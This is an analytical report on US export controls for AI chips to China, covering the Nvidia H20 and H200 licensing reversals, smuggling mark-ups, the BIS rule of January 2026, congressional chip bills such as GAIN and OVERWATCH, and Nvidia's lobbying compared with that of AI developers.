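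Nvidia gets none of the mark-up on chips smuggled into China, because it has already sold them at its ordinary price to the first buyer. It still earns revenue from those chips, so it loses fewer sales under weak enforcement than it would under strict enforcement.

The mark-up smugglers charge on AI chips would disappear if everyone could trade freely, as would the discount on Russian oil. Smugglers do best when the controls remain law but officials enforce them poorly. Repeal would put most of them out of business, so unlike Nvidia, they have an interest in keeping the controls.

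The mark-up also gives a rough idea of what legal sales would be worth to Chinese buyers. A company that pays $489,000 for a unit presumably expects at least that much value from it. At the American price, it would save $163,000 and no longer have to worry about hidden defects or missing technical support. A company that would have paid even more, or could not find a smuggler, would gain more.

There are fairly few such buyers, since only large cloud companies and AI developers need thousands of advanced chips. By Olson's reasoning, a group this small should be well organised, but it has little direct influence in Washington. It also has to persuade the Chinese government, which has been restricting sales that the United States had approved.

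### How the gains compare with those from oil

The table compares some of the gains from breaking or relaxing the two kinds of restriction. The last column covers only the direct financial or commercial cost. The public may also suffer the harm that each restriction is meant to prevent.

| Restriction | Who gains | How much each | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi oil embargo | Syria | About $3.1 billion over the whole embargo | Iraq, which sold at half price |
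| Oil-for-Food | Bayoil, a trading company | Over $60 million, at 30 cents a barrel | The UN account that paid for Iraqi civilians' supplies |
| Sanctions on Russian oil | A refinery using 200,000 barrels a day | $1 million a day, at a $5 discount | Russia |
| Chip controls | Nvidia | Up to $13 billion a year in gross profit, at pre-ban sales | American companies that compete with Chinese AI developers |
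| Chip controls | AMD | About $390 million in sales in one quarter | The same companies |
| Chip controls | US Treasury | At most $220 million in one quarter | Nvidia, which absorbs the tariff |
| Chip controls | Smugglers | About $163,000 a unit, shared among them | Chinese buyers |

Nvidia's $13 billion is an estimate of what it would earn if its old trade returned, while Syria actually received its cheap oil. The difference in scale is still large, since Nvidia's revenue from China in the year before the ban was higher than the roughly $11 billion Iraq earned from smuggling oil during the entire embargo.

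The gains from chips are also more concentrated. About 2,400 companies took part in the abuses that Paul Volcker's inquiry found in the Oil-for-Food Programme, and several governments bought oil outside it. Those beneficiaries were spread across many countries, and few had any say in American policy. Nvidia is an American company, and its own government decides on its export licences. Bayoil was also American, but far smaller.

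### Are concentrated gains more damaging?

Nvidia would gain from relaxed chip controls, but its gain may be much smaller than its lost Chinese sales suggest, and other powerful American companies gain from keeping the controls. Nvidia's interest in relaxing them may therefore not be enough to make chip controls weaken faster than oil sanctions.

How much a ban costs Nvidia depends on whether someone else will buy the chips. A chip might sell for $30,000 and cost $7,500 to make. If a ban stops Nvidia from selling it to China and no one else will buy it, Nvidia loses the $22,500 it would have made, or the full $30,000 if the chip already exists. If an American company is waiting to buy it at the same price, Nvidia loses nothing.

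Since the ban, American and other buyers have mostly been waiting for chips. "Cloud GPUs are sold out," Huang said when Nvidia announced its results in November 2025, referring to the processors that data centres use for AI. *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (Global News, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company forecast 70 per cent revenue growth in the next financial year and warned of shortages of memory components. Between the quarter to July and the quarter to October, Nvidia's reported revenue rose by $19.6 billion to $115.8 billion. That increase is more than the $17.1 billion the company billed in China in the whole year before the ban.

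Buyers outside China do not take every chip that Nvidia is barred from selling there. The H20 charge shows how much a company can lose on a chip designed for a single market, and the smaller H200 charge suggests that buyers waiting for the newest systems have less use for older ones. Selling surplus H200s to China would have been nearly pure gain for Nvidia. But the company can avoid most such losses by planning for a ban, and its recent forecasts exclude data-centre sales to China.

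Chipmakers can redirect blocked sales to other countries because the chip controls apply to only some buyers. An agreement that limited compute everywhere would remove that option, so chipmakers would have far more to lose. Nvidia's good results since 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how chipmakers would respond to such an agreement.

Among American companies, chip controls mainly benefit those that use the chips. When supply is short, a ban on sales to China leaves more chips for everyone else and may hold down the price. American AI developers also benefit if their Chinese competitors have less compute. The government recognised this conflict of interest in its January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

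These companies matter to Nvidia as well as to politicians. Customers based in the United States bought $60.1 billion worth of its products in the quarter to July 2026, nearly eight times as much as customers based in China. Olson's reasoning applies to both sides, because the largest cloud companies and AI developers are also few and rich enough to campaign on their own. But their interests are mixed. A cloud company may welcome less competition for chips but object to rules that stop it renting them to Chinese customers abroad.

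Nvidia has a longer-term reason to want access to China. Open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run, are spreading quickly, and many of the leading ones come from Chinese developers. Nvidia warns investors that it could lose sales if people run these models mainly on competitors' hardware. Developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have more reason to write software for a competitor's. If this concern guides Nvidia, it would keep pressing for access even in years when it could sell every chip at home.

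The financial pressure to relax controls would also rise if the AI boom slowed. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. If American demand fell short, the company would have paid for chips with no obvious buyer, and China would become a much more valuable market. Chip controls may therefore come under the greatest financial strain when chips are plentiful, unlike oil sanctions, which were strained most in 2026 when oil was scarce and governments wanted more of it.

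## How the United States reversed its ban on Nvidia sales to China

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. In July it promised to let the sales resume, and in December President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which is more than six times as powerful. Nvidia had as much to gain from the Chinese market in April as in July, so its financial stake does not explain the reversal.

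### The April ban and the July reversal

Pressure to restrict the H20 grew in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled American ones. DeepSeek had used H20s among other chips. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China warned the administration that the chip could help China develop advanced AI. In February, a senator from each party called for controls on the H20.

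Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had access to the president throughout this period. He visited the White House in late January (Fortune, 2025), and on 4 April he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported that the White House then put new restrictions on hold, citing two people who knew of the plans. One of them said the pause followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centres.

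On 9 April, the day their report came out, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20s to China. Either the White House had changed its mind again within days, or the two sources were out of date. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

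The licence requirement worked as a ban because the government granted no licences until August. Nvidia could not complete $2.5 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to late April. Chinese companies had expected the restriction and, as Feng and Allyn noted, had reportedly bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Much of that must have been orders for later delivery, because Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to late April came to only $4.6 billion.

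The trade war between the two countries was at its height, with tariffs reaching 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American ones. China also stopped exporting rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, cars and weapons. Gordon (2025) writes in *U.S.-China chip war* that China supplies about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and that the loss of these exports halted industries in the United States and Europe. In late May the United States extended its own export controls to chip-design software and aircraft parts.

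Negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June, and agreed that the United States would lift some of its newest controls and China would ease its restrictions on rare earths. The H20 did not seem to be part of the deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, told Congress in June that the administration had tightened chip controls, not eased them, citing the H20 as an example. *London Calling*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise described China's complaints about semiconductor restrictions as apparently still not open to negotiation.

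In July Huang met Trump again. On the 14th, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

### The government's 15 per cent

Trump wanted a share of the revenue from China in return for the licences. At a press conference on 11 August, he said that Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions and that he had told Huang to pay the country because "I'm giving you a release", according to KNAU's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Trump had asked for 20 per cent, and Huang had bargained him down to 15. AMD agreed to the same terms for the MI308.

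The arrangement was legally weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, said in the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) that a 15 per cent charge on sales was plainly a tax, whatever the government called it, and that he did not expect it to last. By the end of August, Nvidia held licences for some Chinese customers but had shipped nothing under them, according to a filing quoted by Capital Brief. H20 sales stayed negligible that autumn, so the government's share hardly mattered.

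### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. He had deliberated with advisers for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The approval did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin.

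The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the announcement through its rule of 15 January 2026, which offers case-by-case review only to exporters that meet a list of conditions.

One condition is that a chip must score below 21,000 on BIS's measure of total processing performance and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second with its memory. The score is roughly the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, while the H20 scores about 2,400. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips for data centres exceed both limits.

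Another condition caps sales of each product to China and Macau at half of US shipments, which BIS measures by total processing performance. If Americans have bought two million H200s, up to one million can go to China. The cap counts all shipments since the product went on sale, so an exporter could send China many older chips at once, even after most American customers had moved on to newer ones. The sales also must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.

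Before export, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips in the United States and confirm that they perform as the application describes. It may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the buyer or seller.

Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, since a cloud company could import chips legally and then rent them to a military user. The exporter must describe the buyer's screening and physical security and list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Military and weapons uses remain prohibited. The old presumption of denial still applies to exporters that cannot certify all of this and to anyone selling to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, but the rule depends heavily on what exporters and their customers report.

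The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200s in Taiwan, so they would not ordinarily pass through the United States on their way to China. Covington (2026), a law firm, explains that the new review policy applies only to chips exported from the United States after testing there, so they would presumably incur the import tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional objection to an export tax, which is probably one reason the government chose it.

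### Approved chips and delivered chips

The best evidence of how BIS used the rule comes from licence records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made public on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes them as the most detailed disclosure ever under the export control law. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications by 11 May. The companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

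BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what the companies requested, which suggests officials did limit quantities. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia says the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

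The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the department added some approved buyers to the list only after they had their licences. The January rule also uses its own legal definition of a military end user, so being on the department's list does not by itself rule out a licence.

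An approval does not show that a sale took place. The entries in the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's accounts, which are a better guide to deliveries, show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, in addition to earlier sales of less than $890 million.

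| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | More than 3.4 million | Licence records to 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD |
| Approved | 879,868 | The same records |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Press report, November 2026, H200 only |
| Sold | Perhaps 110,000 | Nvidia's revenue to 25 October, at an assumed $30,000 a chip |

The last figure is a rough estimate. If the chips sold for $20,000 each, the number would be about 165,000, still less than a fifth of the approvals. The Hong Kong figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. At $30,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's recorded sales, so both figures can be right only if Nvidia had not yet counted most of those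 chips as sold. The chips were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants to reduce its reliance on American technology, was withholding permission for large imports.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. The approvals remained in place, and on 20 November Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, is due to testify on 17 December to a Senate committee about the exports, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

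### A bargain with China

The trade truce best explains the timing of the H20 reversal. On 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia's announcement, three senior officials linked the reversal to the trade talks. Lutnick said the United States had told China it would resume sales as part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the decision part of the overall negotiation. Bessent said the H20 ban had been a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

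Bessent was inconsistent, however. In June he had denied that the agreement with China was a quid pro quo, and at the end of July, after another round of talks, he said there was no exchange involving export controls. International Trade Today (2025) reported that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said US export controls had not come up. Greer was describing only those two days of talks, which took place two weeks after the government had promised the licences, so his statement does little to rule out an earlier bargain.

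Officials also had reasons to either understate or overstate the link between the H20 decision and rare earths. The United States has traditionally kept national security controls out of trade negotiations, so admitting to a trade would look bad. But once critics attacked the decision, it was easier to defend as a concession that had secured rare earths than as a favour to one company.

The other controls that the United States lifted are more reliable evidence than these statements. By early July it had told suppliers of chip-design software that its restrictions on them were over, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*, and had agreed to scale back restrictions on aircraft parts. Huang's lobbying for the H20 can hardly explain these decisions. Tom's Hardware also covered reports that month that Trump had frozen new export restrictions to help the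 talks.

A bargain explains the H200 decision less well. Trump said that Xi had "responded positively", but he did not name anything China had given in return, and the Chinese government went on to restrict imports of the chip. If China had made a concession to get access to the H200, it would probably have used that access more. Trump may have offered the chip to preserve the truce, without asking for a specific concession.

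### Persuasion and revenue

Trump's own account supports the idea that Huang persuaded him. Trump said Huang asked him to ease the H20 restriction, and the two then haggled over the price. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang.

The main problem with this explanation is that Huang already had access to the administration when it imposed the ban in April. He had been to the White House and Mar-a-Lago, and Nvidia had reportedly promised new American investment. His access therefore cannot on its own explain why the government reversed the ban in July. He might simply have failed at first and succeeded later, but rare earths had become a much more urgent problem by July, which would have made his case easier to accept.

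Huang's influence also had limits. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. Four months later he allowed sales of the H200 but excluded Blackwell, the line Nvidia most wanted to sell.

Revenue probably did not cause the July reversal, because the government promised the licences almost a month before Trump announced the 15 per cent payment. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst quoted by Gordon, saw the payment as an add-on to a decision that came out of the trade talks. Revenue may have mattered more in December, when Trump included the 25 per cent charge in his original announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent had said money from the H20 deal would help pay down the national debt. But a 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of quarterly sales raises at most $600 million a quarter, which is tiny compared with a debt of tens of trillions.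 The charge may have been more useful politically, since it let Trump present the sales as a benefit to taxpayers.

### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Administration officials also argued that there was a strategic reason to sell Nvidia's chips to Chinese developers. The developers would keep writing software for those chips, making it harder for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to build a market for its own. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software on which AI runs. TechCentral reported him as saying that the aim was to stay "one step ahead of what they can build".

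For the H20, this reasoning is at least coherent. Bessent said Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, in which case a ban would cost Nvidia sales without denying China much. But nobody in the administration pointed to a new Chinese chip that had appeared since April, when the government considered the H20 dangerous enough to ban. Officials' descriptions of the H20 changed faster than its market position did. Bessent called it "very upper-end" in June, Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip in July, and Trump called it obsolete in August.

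The same reasoning applies poorly to the H200. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, a specialist in China and technology, wrote that the H200 was better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. The United States should therefore have refused to sell it under Bessent's test, which was whether China already had an equivalent. The H200 was also considerably more than one step ahead.

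Nvidia had itself argued for dependence. In its July statement, it urged that every civilian AI model should run best on American technology. When officials repeated the argument, they may have been adopting Huang's view or expressing one they already held, and the public record does not show which. The two explanations overlap because one way companies lobby a government is by giving it a strategic reason to do what they want.

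### The arguments over the sales

The administration argues that it is selling China older chips under conditions while withholding the best ones. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should change with technology and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American industry. In the post announcing the H200 decision, Trump (2025) complained that his predecessor's rules had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. Nvidia's trouble selling surplus H20s outside China partly supports this complaint.

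Critics reply that a chip doesn't have to be the newest to be useful, because a data centre can combine many weaker chips to train advanced models. A country with more chips can also build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. McGuire argues that AI hardware is the only important input in which the United States has a large lead, and that chip controls are therefore the only American policy able to slow China's progress.

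McGuire estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the AI computing power that China could add from its own production in 2026. By that estimate, the 879,868 approved chips would have increased that addition by about 60 per cent, and the 110,000 or so that Nvidia may have sold by late October by only about 7 per cent. The harm so far is probably much smaller than he feared, but mainly because the Chinese government limited imports. The American licences would have allowed a large increase.

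Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China scholar writing in the same collection, doubts that sales can keep China dependent for long, because she expects it to buy American chips only while it learns to make its own. She also thinks Chinese leaders learned from the reversal that the United States backs down under pressure, which weakens any later controls. The Chinese government's limits on the H200 support part of both arguments. Chinese leaders evidently agree with Lutnick that buying American chips would create dependence, so they are trying not to buy too many.

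Some critics objected more to how the government made the decision than to what it decided. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said that charging for licences suggested American security principles were for sale. Jennifer Lind, a scholar of international relations, told Gordon that political whim had replaced careful calculation about Chinese military power. In August 2025 the historian Chris Miller thought the backlash over the H20 would discourage the government from weakening controls further, but Trump approved sales of the H200 to China four months later.

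### Fatigue or a change of strategy?

The H20 reversal does not look like ordinary fatigue. The United States tightened its controls in April 2025 and began to loosen them three months later, too soon for officials to have tired of enforcing them. Keeping the controls had become more damaging because China was withholding rare earths, not because AI chips had become more valuable. A country that controlled some other vital material could have used it to press for the end of an embargo on almost any product. The July decision is therefore good evidence that a target country can bargain its way out of a restriction, but weak evidence that AI's commercial value speeds fatigue.

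The H200 decision is better evidence for that hypothesis. No shortage comparable to the one in rare earths compelled the government to act, the chip was much more powerful, and Nvidia, which stood to profit, had lobbied for months. McGuire also noted that the leading AI models were just beginning to show significant strategic capabilities, so the danger seemed, if anything, to be growing.

The government became less willing to withhold compute from China, even allowing for improvements in American chips. Kessler's remark about changing technology suggests another defence, that the United States can raise the ceiling to keep China a fixed distance behind its best chips without weakening enforcement. But the best American chip that China could legally buy went from the H20, with a score of about 2,400, to the H200, with a score of 15,800. Nvidia's best chips did not improve nearly that much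 in the same year, so the distance shrank.

On balance, the H200 decision was a change of strategy that Nvidia's lobbying probably helped bring about. The administration announced it openly, attached conditions and defended it as good for American security. It still withheld Blackwell chips, and in November 2026 tightened the rules on remote access. A government tired of enforcing its controls would be less likely to add new ones. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' collection, noted that a later change in policy could always restore the controls.

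The difference may matter little to other members of the enforcement coalition. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, warned in July 2025 that allies would wonder why they should restrict their own sales of goods such as chip-making machines when the United States was willing to trade away its controls. Similarly, if the most powerful members of an agreement to limit frontier AI treated enforcement as something to exchange for lower tariffs or minerals, any serious trade dispute between them could weaken the agreement, even if none of them had changed its mind about the danger.

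## Industry lobbying in Congress for and against chip controls

A company that profits from loose chip controls has to get old restrictions relaxed and keep Congress from passing new ones. Blocking new ones is usually easier, because a bill can die in committee, fail in either chamber or be vetoed, and its opponents need to succeed at only one of these stages.

Blocking new restrictions matters because existing ones gradually cover less of the trade, even if no official announces a relaxation. Smugglers find new routes, Chinese companies turn to remote access, and designers build products that fall just under the legal limits.

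### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to serve American customers before selling powerful AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). The rule would have cost Nvidia almost nothing if chips were plentiful. But chips were scarce in late 2025, so American customers might have claimed all of the newest ones, and the rule would then have worked much like a ban on those sales.

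Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, championed the bill, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, defended it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Supporters of GAIN tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is almost certain to become law. But congressional leaders negotiate that text in private and can drop a measure without a public vote. On 3 December 2025 Bloomberg Law reported that they had left GAIN out.

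Huang held a closed-door meeting with Republican senators that day, probably too late to change the outcome. Warren later criticised him for the meeting and for lobbying to kill the bill, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. Five days after the meeting, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The White House therefore had its own reason to oppose GAIN, which might have obstructed that decision. Nvidia wanted GAIN to fail and the sales to be approved, so it is hard to tell how much its lobbying added to what the president already intended.

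A year later Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN bill. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so only part of the money can have gone toward fighting GAIN.

BIS put a weaker version of the idea into its January 2026 rule, which requires that sales to China not delay American orders. An agency can rewrite its own rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. By December 2026 Huang himself was endorsing the principle, writing in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first.

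### The chip bills of 2026

By November 2026, lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chip-making equipment.

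A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for months considered the company the biggest opponent of OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia of calling members of Congress and telling them to vote against any limits on its sales to China. White House officials criticised Mast for promoting his own bill.

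Trade associations can oppose a bill on a company's behalf. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has no written confirmation from Nvidia, which did not respond to questions about his account. But his account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software.

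Lobbyists can also weaken a bill they cannot stop. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version a House committee passed in March 2026 with the original of May 2025. The later version gives the Commerce Department more time to require tracking, up to a year after enactment, and lets it choose among several methods. One is "periodic" inspection, which might give a buyer time to move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but has no direct evidence.

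The Senate Banking Committee moved more slowly than the House committee. In June 2026 Warren and other members were still calling for a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, according to a committee statement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A chairman can hold up a bill by not scheduling a markup. Banks nevertheless got OVERWATCH into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

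A scandal then broke over Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, but the Chinese government denies that she is a spy. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports. On 3 December the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Later that morning he opened a hearing where Huang testified. Huang had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive.

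Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one negotiators needed to add OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defence bill. OVERWATCH would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions on remote access. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

None of this was law in early December. Leaders had yet to release the final text, and the White House had not publicly backed the measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further restrictions and had said in November that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

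If the bills pass, Nvidia will have lost the kind of fight it won a year earlier. The scandal probably helped the bills, because siding with a company in private negotiations is riskier for a senator when the company is prominent in the news. It can't be the only reason, since the House committee had advanced all three bills and Banks had secured a place for OVERWATCH months before the scandal. Nvidia also had less to lose in 2026, since it had stopped shipping H200s and the administration was already withholding Blackwell chips.

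Trump treated the H20 and perhaps the H200 as chips he could offer China. The law would still matter because it would stop him from doing the same with Blackwell for 18 months.

### What Nvidia spends on lobbying

Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, nearly eight times as much, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Its spending continued at about the same rate in the first half of 2026. The table compares its spending with that of two AI developers and Meta, the biggest spender among technology companies. The 2026 figures come from Nvidia's filing, Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy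 fights* (2026).

| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.29 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

Customers based in China bought $19.7 billion of Nvidia's products in the year to January 2026. Nvidia spent about 25 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue from these customers.

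Even a small effect on policy would repay such spending. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 earned it about $1.2 billion, if it kept half after manufacturing costs and the tariff. A $5 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of one more such quarter by just over 0.4 percentage points. This is the advantage that Olson saw in small groups. Nvidia does not spend far more, presumably because its executives think that more lobbyists would add little to the influence they already have.

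The money also pays for lobbying on much besides chip controls. In its disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed energy, competition, the computer industry and defence as well as trade. Only the trade entry named bills then before Congress: the Chip Security Act, OVERWATCH and the Remote Access Security Act. The form gives the subject of the lobbying but not whether Nvidia was for or against each bill.

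### Influence that the filings miss

The same disclosure gives a better idea of how Nvidia gets access to policymakers. Four of its five lobbyists had worked in government, including at the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the office of the US Trade Representative. One had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who favours strong controls on AI chips. The company reported contacting both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council, among others.

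A chief executive who talks to the president may influence policy more than all the lobbyists, but reports of lobbying spending don't measure that access. Besides the meetings in 2025, Trump invited Huang to go with him to China in May 2026 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). When Huang stepped down in November, Trump called him twice. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

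The lobbying totals also exclude gifts and investments. Nvidia donated to Trump's inauguration fund and to his White House ballroom, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Won Trump’s Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit*. More than two dozen members of Congress reported trading Nvidia shares in 2025, which gives some of them a personal interest in the company's success. But that interest does not reliably predict their views. McCaul's family sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of the shares in June 2025, and he still wants strict controls.

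Lobbying spending also does not reliably predict results. Meta spent more than five times as much as Nvidia in 2025, yet both parties still frequently target it over children's safety online. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in each of the first two quarters of 2026, but in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, forcing it to take its models offline while it negotiated.

### AI developers as a counterweight

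Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest example of a well-funded company with a commercial reason to support chip controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for strict limits on chips for China. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and listed export controls among the issues it lobbied on. Axios reported that its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials from the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

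Some of that lobbying probably concerned Anthropic's own problems. "Export controls" could mean the rules on Nvidia's sales to China or those that Commerce had just imposed on Anthropic's models, and the quarterly total can't be divided between them. Anthropic also lobbied on cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement and health care. Axios does not list export controls among the lobbying issues for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. So there is little evidence that AI developers broadly lobby for chip controls, even though they appear to have a strong common interest in doing so.

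American developers' interest in chip controls will probably last as long as Chinese developers compete with them and need American chips. It could outlast a chip shortage. If chips became plentiful, American developers would no longer need priority access, but they would still gain from a competitor's lack of compute. Their incentive to support controls would then be strongest when Nvidia's incentive to sell its surplus to China was also strongest.

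It is less certain that they would act on it. A developer that depends on Nvidia for scarce chips has reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company. Anthropic's experience in June also shows how much an AI developer can lose when it falls out with the administration. Nvidia's chief executive has had much better relations with the president than Anthropic.

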